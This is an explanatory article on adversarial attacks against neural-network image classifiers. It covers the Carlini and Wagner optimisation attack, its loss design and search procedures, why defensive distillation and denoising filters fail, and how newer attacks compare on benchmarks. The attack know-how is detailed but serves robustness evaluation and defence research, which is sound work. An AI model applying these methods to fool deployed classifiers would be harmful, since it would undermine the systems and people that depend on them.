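# Why denoising defences fail against Carlini and Wagner attacks on neural-network classifiers

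## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning them away

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a neural network labels it wrongly, though a person would still label it correctly. A denoising defence cleans each image with a blur, a compression step or a second neural network before the network classifies it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change along with other noise. Some denoising defences instead compare the network's predictions before and after cleaning, and reject images when the two don't match. All of these defences are commonly tested against the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, named after the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

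Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed that deep image classifiers have adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour and gave a fast way to exploit it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used their attack to defeat defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

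### From pixels to a label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, x. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour picture gives three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and a function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

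F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives about 88%, 12% and under 1%. By convention people read these numbers as probabilities, but predictions that a network gives 88% are not guaranteed to be right 88% of the time. The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. Together, the entries give the direction in which small pixel changes raise the score fastest. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels slightly in a direction that raises a wrong class's score relative to the right one's, then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process.

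Most of the evidence on denoising comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. The version of ImageNet that researchers usually test on has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Undefended classifiers do very well on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best recorded accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

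MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in how easily an attacker can fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that flipping the lowest-order bit of each pixel is enough to change an ImageNet label, whereas CIFAR-10 needs distortions about three times as large and MNIST about ten times as large. A defence that has succeeded only on MNIST has therefore succeeded only on the dataset that is easiest to defend.

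### Adversarial examples and their distance from the original

If a network C labels an image x correctly, an untargeted adversarial example is a nearby image x′ to which C gives any other label. For a targeted example, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and needs C(x′) = t, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted problem as an optimisation problem of finding the shortest perturbation r for which C labels x + r as t and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

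Three distance measures are commonly used to define "nearby". If an image of three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), is changed to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the differences are 0, 0.3 and −0.4.

- L0 counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16: 0.5.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one value: 0.4.

Limits on different measures allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker may change a single value by 0.5 or every value by about 0.009. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by about 0.031, and moving them all by that much gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. None of these measures captures what a human eye notices, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but they are exact, and laboratories can use them to compare results.

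### Why denoising looked promising

The case for denoising starts from how well networks tolerate random noise. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST and found perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4% to 5% of images. If networks tolerate random noise much larger than the attacker's change, removing a little noise should restore the right label and leave ordinary images alone.

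Adversarial noise can be much smaller than random noise because it moves an image straight towards the decision boundary (the surface on which the label changes). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the distance from an image to this boundary with the length of random noise needed to cross it. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, an attacker can reach it with noise of length r. Random noise mostly runs alongside the boundary. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of its length moves the image towards the boundary, so it needs a length of roughly r√d. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this still holds when the boundary curves gently. In their ImageNet example, √d is about 400.

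*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gave another reason to expect cleaning to help. Natural photographs fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, and a network learns to behave sensibly only there. An adversarial perturbation probably takes an image out of that region, so a tool that returns the image to it, or to something like it, might undo the damage. JPEG compression was an obvious candidate because photographs in most datasets started out as JPEG files. In one example, the network labelled a picture of a lizard "agama" with probability 0.99. A change of 1/255 per pixel turned the label into "rock crab" at 0.93, and compressing the altered picture restored "agama" at 0.96.

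On average the recovery was less complete. Across the ImageNet validation images, the small attack lowered the probability of the original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. Compression barely helped against perturbations five and ten times as large. As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues took the change that compression makes to an image, shuffled it among the pixels and added it back. This "JPG noise" was exactly as large as the real change but restored nothing, so the size of the change does not explain the recovery. The √d argument may explain why, since it applies on both sides of the boundary. Once an adversarial image lies some way past the boundary, random noise is as unlikely to carry it back as it was to carry the original across. A denoiser therefore has to move the image in the right direction.

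In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into clean ones. The auto-encoders repaired at least 90% of the errors, even on adversarial examples made for a different network. But a denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer classifier, and an attacker can use its gradients too. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combination, they fooled it with smaller changes than the original network had required. On their convolutional network, the average distortion, by their per-pixel measure, dropped from 0.095 to 0.038. They suspected that the auto-encoder had introduced blind spots of its own because it was trained without regard to the classification task.

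Some attacks can survive even a good denoiser. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the available directions needs only about ten times the minimum distortion required without that restriction. This figure is a rough guide, because the directions that a real denoiser lets through are not random, but it suggests that a filter could block most perturbations and still leave the attacker enough directions to succeed.

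### Two uses of a denoiser

The simplest defence cleans the image x to get D(x), returns the classifier's label for the result, C(D(x)), and discards the original. It works only if cleaning restores the right label.

The alternative is to use the denoiser as a detector. The network classifies both x and D(x), and the system rejects the image if the two answers differ too much. A change of label is the crudest sign of trouble. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the full lists of probabilities, and a follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the score as a sum of absolute differences:

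score(x) = Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − F(D(x))ᵢ|

If cleaning moves the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the score is the total change, 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. An ordinary image should score near zero, because cleaning hardly changes its probabilities. The system rejects any image that scores above a threshold.

Xu and colleagues recommend their filters only for detection, since an attacker can exploit a filter used alone. An attacker facing a detector must also make the image keep its wrong label, with much the same probabilities, after cleaning. Some systems, such as *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), combine detection and cleaning. MagNet rejects images that look very unlike the training data and passes the rest through an auto-encoder before classifying them.

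### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker builds adversarial examples for the bare classifier, unaware that a denoiser protects it. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier completely and knows the method of defence, but not the defence's parameters, such as the trained weights of an auto-encoder. A white-box attacker knows everything and can compute gradients through the whole system. These names vary between papers. Meng and Chen's "blackbox" results concern attackers who built their examples without reference to the defence, while Carlini and Wagner in 2017 used "black-box" for roughly what Meng and Chen call "graybox".

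A grey-box attacker who lacks the defence's weights can still train a substitute and attack that. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network frequently fools another that does the same job.

MagNet's accuracy depended on what the attacker knew. Meng and Chen trained several auto-encoders and had the system pick one at random. Accuracy on CW adversarial examples was 80% when the attacker could not tell which one was in use, and zero when the attacker knew. Accuracy also depended on the distance measure. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that, against oblivious attacks, MagNet did well when the attack kept L2 small but less well when it was built around L1, the sum of the absolute changes. A robustness claim therefore cannot be checked unless it specifies both the attacker and the distance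 measure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the full statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), also notes that success rates from different threat models are not comparable.

Carlini and colleagues go further and argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They borrow this principle from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A defender may also keep a secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. They regard resistance to an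 oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that is no evidence of resistance to future attacks. They want defences evaluated with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the complete defence using knowledge of how it works.

### Counting successes and failures

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it rejects by mistake. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that rejects everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting one against the other. Meng and Chen set their thresholds using ordinary images held back from training, to keep false positives under a chosen limit.

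Where attacks are rare, a detector's false-positive rate has to be low. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 are adversarial, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 90 adversarial images but also rejects 495 clean ones. Carlini and Wagner estimated in 2017 that a practical system would probably need a false-positive rate well below 1%.

For a classifier, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within a stated limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses limits of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. Testers cannot try every perturbation, and exact methods are impractical for large networks, so in practice they run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly.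 If a network labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack fools it on 600 of those, robust accuracy is at most 35%. A better attack might lower that bound to 5%. Because an attack gives only an upper bound, a weak or badly tuned one makes a defence look stronger than it is.

For defences that reject images, Meng and Chen count a rejection as correct if the image is adversarial and as an error if it is ordinary. The CW attack has no fixed distortion limit and returns the smallest distortion it could find for each image. A tester can therefore report the average of those distortions, or choose a limit such as 0.5 in L2 and count the correctly labelled images for which the attack needed a larger distortion.

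## Running the Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the targeted problem that Szegedy and colleagues stated, with δ for the change to the image x and t for the wrong class that the attacker wants:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

Gradient descent cannot solve the problem in this form. The label C(x + δ) stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to decide how to change δ. An ordinary gradient step can also push a pixel value outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner replace the label with a penalty that changes gradually, and they express the pixels in terms of an unbounded variable.

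### Replacing the label with a penalty

The penalty is a function f that is zero or negative when the network answers t and positive otherwise. It joins the distance in a single sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much a wrong label is worth in distance. For f, Carlini and Wagner settled on the gap between two logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. If the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the target is the second class, f is 5 − 3 = 2. It falls as the target's logit rises or the largest other logit drops, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f stops falling there, leaving only the distance to reduce. With κ at 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5, which requires a larger distortion. According to *DASH* (2025),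 κ is usually 0. Testers raise it when they want adversarial examples that transfer to other networks or survive a filter.

For an untargeted attack, the gap is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. A tester can also run the targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner consider this slower but often more accurate.

### A classifier with two features

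Suppose an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and the network has only two classes. The correct class's logit exceeds the target's by a score of 3x₁ + x₂, so the weights are (3, 1). The input (2/3, 0) has a score of 2. Leaving the pixel limits aside and setting κ to 0, the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂, 0)

While the score is positive, the gradient is zero where 2δ₁ + 3c = 0 and 2δ₂ + c = 0. That gives δ = −(c/2)(3, 1), and the score becomes 2 − 5c.

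With c = 0.2, the best change is (−0.3, −0.1). The score is still 1, so the attack fails. With c = 0.4, the best change is (−0.6, −0.2), which brings the score to 0, and the attack just succeeds. The distortion is √(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.632. This equals the straight-line distance from the input to the decision boundary, 2/√10, so no smaller change would work. With κ = 1, the score would have to reach −1, which takes c = 0.6 and a distortion of 0.949.

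A tester uses binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack works. If the attack fails at 0.2 and succeeds at 0.4, the tester tries 0.3. If that fails with a score of 0.5, the tester tries 0.35, and continues to narrow the range in this way. The tester keeps the successful result with the least distortion.

A larger c does no harm in this example, because the minimum stays on the boundary, but it does in a real network. The first steps of gradient descent then move in the direction that reduces f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can settle on an adversarial example further from the original input than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with more distortion. Choosing the smallest successful c gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest achieved with any c in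 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Stopping the search for c early makes a defence look better than it is. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports better results after raising the number of search steps from 5 to 10 in Foolbox, a library of attacks. A tester who copies settings from a paper should also check which term c multiplies. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) multiplies the distance by c, as Szegedy and colleagues did earlier, so a larger c there puts more weight on keeping the change to the input small.

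### Keeping the pixels valid

The solution to the two-feature example moves the input to (0.067, −0.2), and −0.2 is not a valid pixel value. Inside the permitted range, the only point that reaches the boundary is (0, 0), at a distance of 0.667. To stay within the range, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel of the altered image as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is. A wᵢ of 0 gives 0.5, a wᵢ of 2 gives 0.982 and a wᵢ of −2 gives 0.018. The attack then searches over w with no constraints at all:

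minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Carlini and Wagner also tried two forms of clipping as alternatives to the tanh variable. An attacker can clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside f can leave a pixel far outside the valid range, where the gradient is zero and the optimiser does not move it back. With the logit loss and random targets on MNIST, the mean distortion was 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside f. (These seem to be squared distances, since their square roots are close to the distortions that Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack.) The tanh variable is convenient, but clipping after each step does not obviously make the attack weaker.

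The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each variable from a running record of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. When comparing design choices, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search over c with 10,000 Adam steps in each, although 1,000 steps were enough to come within 5% of the optimum in 92% of runs. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so they recommend restarting from several random points near the original, no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

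In the last step, the attacker rounds each value in the image to the nearest of 256 brightness levels, because the optimiser works with continuous numbers and a stored image does not. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, in which case a greedy search changes one value at a time by one level until the image is adversarial again. This search never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. A tester who skips the rounding may report adversarial examples that an ordinary image file cannot store.

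### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f before choosing the logit gap. The table gives their results on MNIST with random targets and the tanh variable. The means again appear to be squared distances. They cover only successful attacks, so a low mean does not indicate a strong attack if the success rate is also low.

| Version of f | Success | Mean distortion |
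|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The attack failed on more than half the images when it used the gap between probabilities, and on none when it used the gap between logits. The two differ only in the softmax step, which flattens out where a network is confident. With two classes, the target's probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is between logits, and its slope with respect to that gap has size p(1 − p). At a gap of 2 the slope is about 0.1. At a gap of 14 it is less than one in a million, although the logits still respond to the pixels as before.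 Carlini and Wagner checked this by moving in a straight line from original images to adversarial ones, and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly.

No single c suits a loss whose slope changes so much during the search. To move the search away from the original image, where the slope is tiny, c has to be enormous. Near the boundary the slope is much larger, so the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance term. For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of more than 500,000. For the loss based on the target's shortfall below 0.5, the search reached an average c of a million. An untargeted attack that uses the cross-entropy of the correct class has the same problem at the start, because the slope has size 1 − p, where p, the probability of the correct class, is close to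 1.

Later descriptions of the attack sometimes get this detail wrong. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) defines the loss as a gap between softmax outputs. If the code matched the formula, the paper's test used a form of the loss that had already proved unreliable on MNIST.

### Versions for L0 and L∞

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed to lowering f. They find the pixel that contributed least, fix it at its original value, and run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. They stop when the L2 attack can no longer succeed, and use the last successful image. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, without regard to the gradient,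 gave L0 distortions 1.5 times as high.

L∞ has a gradient, but only for the single largest change. If one pixel has moved by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the penalty pushes down the first and ignores the second. On the next step they swap places, and the search goes back and forth between them. The L∞ version therefore penalises every change that exceeds a threshold τ, by the amount of the excess:

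minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, τ drops by 10% and the attack runs again from the solution it just found. Both versions start with a very low c and double it until the attack works.

### Results in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. With a random target for each image, the mean L2 distortion was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet, and the attack succeeded every time. The next-best attack was DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed a distortion of 0.85, against 0.17 for the CW attack on the easiest wrong class. On ImageNet the figures were 0.91 and 0.32.

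A distortion of 0.33, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. The ImageNet network took larger images, 299 by 299 pixels, where a distortion of 0.96 spread the same way would change each value by less than half a level. Rounding needs attention because these changes are so small.

The L∞ version of the attack improved less on earlier methods. An existing method that takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign did about as well, and for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10 it found smaller changes than the L∞ attack did (0.0078 against 0.0092). All these figures come from undefended networks of 2016, including a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy, so they are not a suitable baseline for testing modern networks.

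### Defensive distillation

The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation. In this defence, the defender trains a network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same architecture, also at temperature T, using the first network's probabilities as labels. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

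Training divides the second network's logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits this large, softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others probabilities so small that the computer often rounds them to zero. The gradient then rounds to zero too, which is why Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method and DeepFool both stalled. One older attack that worked from the logits also failed, because it gave changes in classes with almost no chance of being chosen the same weight as changes in leading classes, and large logits made this flaw worse.

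The two-feature classifier shows why the CW attack still works. Multiplying its weights by 100 raises the score from 2 to 200. The target's probability falls from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so an attack on the probabilities gets a gradient of zero. The CW attack uses logits instead. The score under attack is now 200 − 50,000c, and the search for c compensates for the larger weights by finding that the score reaches zero at c = 0.004. The decision boundary has not moved, so the best change is still (−0.6, −0.2), with a distortion of 0.632.

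The CW attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. Distillation raised the mean distortion for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this benefit marginal. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still under three brightness levels per value. The CW attack's mean distortion had a correlation of only −0.05 with the temperature T, whereas raising T from 1 to 100 had cut the success of an older attack on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%.

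This is an early case of gradient masking, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define as a defence that keeps a model from revealing meaningful gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who has another way to search for them can still find them.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a second network. When the second network was also ordinary, the share of examples that fooled it rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ = 20. Fooling a distilled network took a higher κ, but at κ = 40 practically every example succeeded. The same test can be run on any defence that blocks gradients.

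### Minimum distance or a fixed limit

The CW attack asks how far an image must move before its label changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) asks how badly the network can do within a limit ε that the tester sets beforehand. It starts from a random point inside the limit and repeats one update, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* gives as

δ ← P(δ + α ∇L)

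L is the loss for the correct label, α is the step size, and P moves δ back to the nearest permitted point if the step takes it outside the limit. For L∞, the attack usually steps along the sign of each gradient entry, and P clips every change to between −ε and ε. There is no c to search for, because distance is a hard constraint rather than part of the sum. *AuxBlocks* (2019) reports that Madry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard method, conjectured that it is the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information.

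On the two-feature classifier, PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5 lowers the score from 2 to 0.42. It cannot reach the decision boundary, which is 0.632 away. With a limit of 1, PGD moves the full distance and lowers the score to −1.16, whereas the CW attack with κ = 0 would have stopped at the boundary, where the score is 0.

An adversarial example on the decision boundary can lose its wrong label after almost any further change, even a slight blur from the denoiser. An oblivious CW attack at κ = 0 produces such examples, so it is close to the easiest test a denoising defence can face.

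PGD is the right test when the threat model already includes a limit, as in public rankings, and the tester wants the robust accuracy at that limit. It also takes less compute, which helps when the tester needs very many adversarial examples. A minimum-distance attack suits cases where nobody has agreed on a limit, or where the tester wants to see how robustness declines as the limit increases. One run gives the robust accuracy at every limit ε, and these values form a robustness curve. PGD has to be run separately at many limits to produce the same curve.

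The curve of accuracy against distortion can change how a defence compares with others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 for ImageNet. At the customary L2 limit of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 70.3% and another 58.9%, but their order reversed at larger distortions. As the L2 limit varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A defender who reports accuracy at only one limit may unintentionally have picked the limit at which the defence does best.

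### Where the attack ranks now

For several years, testers generally used PGD for L∞ and the CW attack for L2. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes these as the usual state of the art for the two norms, and the evaluation guide that Carlini and colleagues published the same year recommended the same pair. Some defence papers still follow this practice. *QShield* (2026), for example, describes the L2 attack as highly recommended for evaluating defences.

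Newer attacks have overtaken the Carlini and Wagner attack, at least when computing time is limited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image and counting forward passes (computing the logits) and backward passes (computing the gradient) separately. It recorded the smallest distortion that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality score measures how close its robustness curve comes to the curve for these smallest distortions, and 100% means that it matched the best result on every image.

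Among L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tied for the highest score, with an average of 92.9% over five models. A variant of APGD that aims at several target classes scored 92.2%, and two minimum-distance attacks, PDGD and FMN, scored 91.7% and 90.8%. The CW attack was outside the top five. The table compares DDN with the five CW implementations that Cinà and colleagues tested, and its last column is the average of the other five columns.

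| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Gradient-obfuscating defence | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
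| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| CW, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

On the undefended network, the best CW implementation ranked 16th out of 42, but was only three points behind the leader. The gap widens on defended networks. The choice of library matters as much as the choice of attack. On the model with confidence-calibrated training, the CW attack scored 95.2% in one library and 44.8% in another. Some versions also failed outright. On the model trained with extra data, the ART version fooled the network on only 61% of images, although it had no limit on distortion. A working attack with no limit should reach 100%, so a tester who sees a lower figure should suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

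The ranking is somewhat unfair to the CW attack because Cinà and colleagues limited its entire search to 2,000 passes, while most implementations use about 10,000 steps by default for each value of c. Carlini and Wagner's own comparison used up to 200,000 steps per image. With that many steps, the CW attack would probably close part of the gap, though the benchmark gives no figure for how much. The limit is less of an excuse for the L∞ version's result. It was among the five worst L∞ attacks, with an average of 62.5%, while the best scored 97.6%.

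Nearly all leading attacks normalise the gradient, so the length of a step does not depend on how steep the loss is. They also tend to shrink their steps as the attack proceeds. FMN, one of these attacks, keeps a distance limit for each image, which it tightens after a success and loosens after a failure. This replaces the search over c, so the attack needs only a single run.

Scionis and colleagues, in the most recent of these comparisons, did not include the CW attack in their L2 tests. Their pool consists of DDN, FMN, PDGD, the related PDPGD, ALMA (which uses an augmented Lagrangian, a penalty method that updates its own weights) and a minimum-distance version of APGD. From this pool they built a combination that divides a fixed number of passes among its members and, in L2, relies on ALMA, PDGD and APGD. On 12 of 13 models not used to design it, the combination, with 12,000 passes per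 image, came at least as close to the best known robustness curve as AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks.

*AttackBench* (2025), the published version of the benchmark, concludes that new defences need testing with attacks other than the usual ones. For a classifier with usable gradients, a sensible L2 test now starts with DDN, APGD or ALMA and then adds the CW attack. The CW objective is still useful for designing an attack on a particular defence, because it is a sum and the tester can add a term for a detector's score.

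None of the newer attacks solves the problem that defensive distillation raised. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it gives misleading results for defences that obscure their gradients or include non-differentiable steps. Many denoisers do one or the other. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

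## Testing fixed filters and thresholds

The simplest denoisers are fixed filters, which treat every image the same way, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of colours. They often do very well in tests against oblivious attackers. The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows how a filter can pass such a test and still give almost no protection against an adaptive attacker.

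### A filter for the two-feature classifier

The classifier's score is 3x₁ + x₂. The CW attack moves the input (2/3, 0), which scores 2, to (0.067, −0.2), which scores 0. Suppose the defender adds a filter that keeps x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 0.1. The original input has x₂ = 0, so the filter doesn't change it. The adversarial input becomes (0.067, −0.02), which scores 0.18. The classifier gives the correct label again, so the filter seems to work.

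An adaptive attacker attacks the filter and the classifier together. Their joint score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2/√9.01, or 0.666. Without the filter it was 0.632, so the filter raises the necessary distortion by only 5%. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is now (−0.666, −0.022), which barely alters x₂, the feature the filter suppresses, and alters x₁ slightly more than before.

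An attacker who has never seen the filter can still defeat it by making the earlier perturbation about 10% larger, which lowers the filtered score to 0. The unfiltered score is then −0.2, so the ordinary CW attack reaches this point with κ near 0.2, at a distortion of 0.695.

A filter helps more when the classifier relies on what the filter removes. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and the input is (2, 0), again ignoring the pixel limits. The score is still 2 and the distance still 0.632, but most of the attacker's change is now in x₂. The filter reduces the weights to (1, 0.3), which triples the distance to 1.92. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter needs a distortion of 3.33, which requires a κ of about 8.5.

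The same filter makes some other inputs easier to attack. The classifier also gives (0, 2/3) a score of 2, but all of it comes from x₂, so the filter cuts the score to 0.2 and the distance to the decision boundary to 0.19. For a linear classifier, this distance is the filtered score divided by the length of the filtered weights. A filter therefore adds robustness only where it shrinks the length of the weights by a larger factor than the score.

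### Mean blur

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran both kinds of test on a 3×3 mean blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. On MNIST, the blur undid 80% of low-confidence CW examples, which had a mean distortion of 2.05. They had to triple the distortion to get high-confidence examples through the blur. On these results alone, the blur looks like a useful defence that takes little computation.

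The blur averages nine pixels, which is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1/9. A convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum, so the blur and the classifier together form a network with one extra layer, and the CW attack runs on it unchanged. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this longer network, the mean distortion did not increase. The earlier threefold increase occurred only because the attacker did not know about the blur.

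### Feature squeezing against oblivious attacks

Feature squeezing, the detector by Xu and colleagues, uses two main kinds of filter. The first reduces the colour depth to b bits by rounding each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels. With 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. The second smooths the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. This removes isolated specks but keeps edges sharp. For colour images, Xu and colleagues add non-local means, which averages similar patches even when they are some distance apart.

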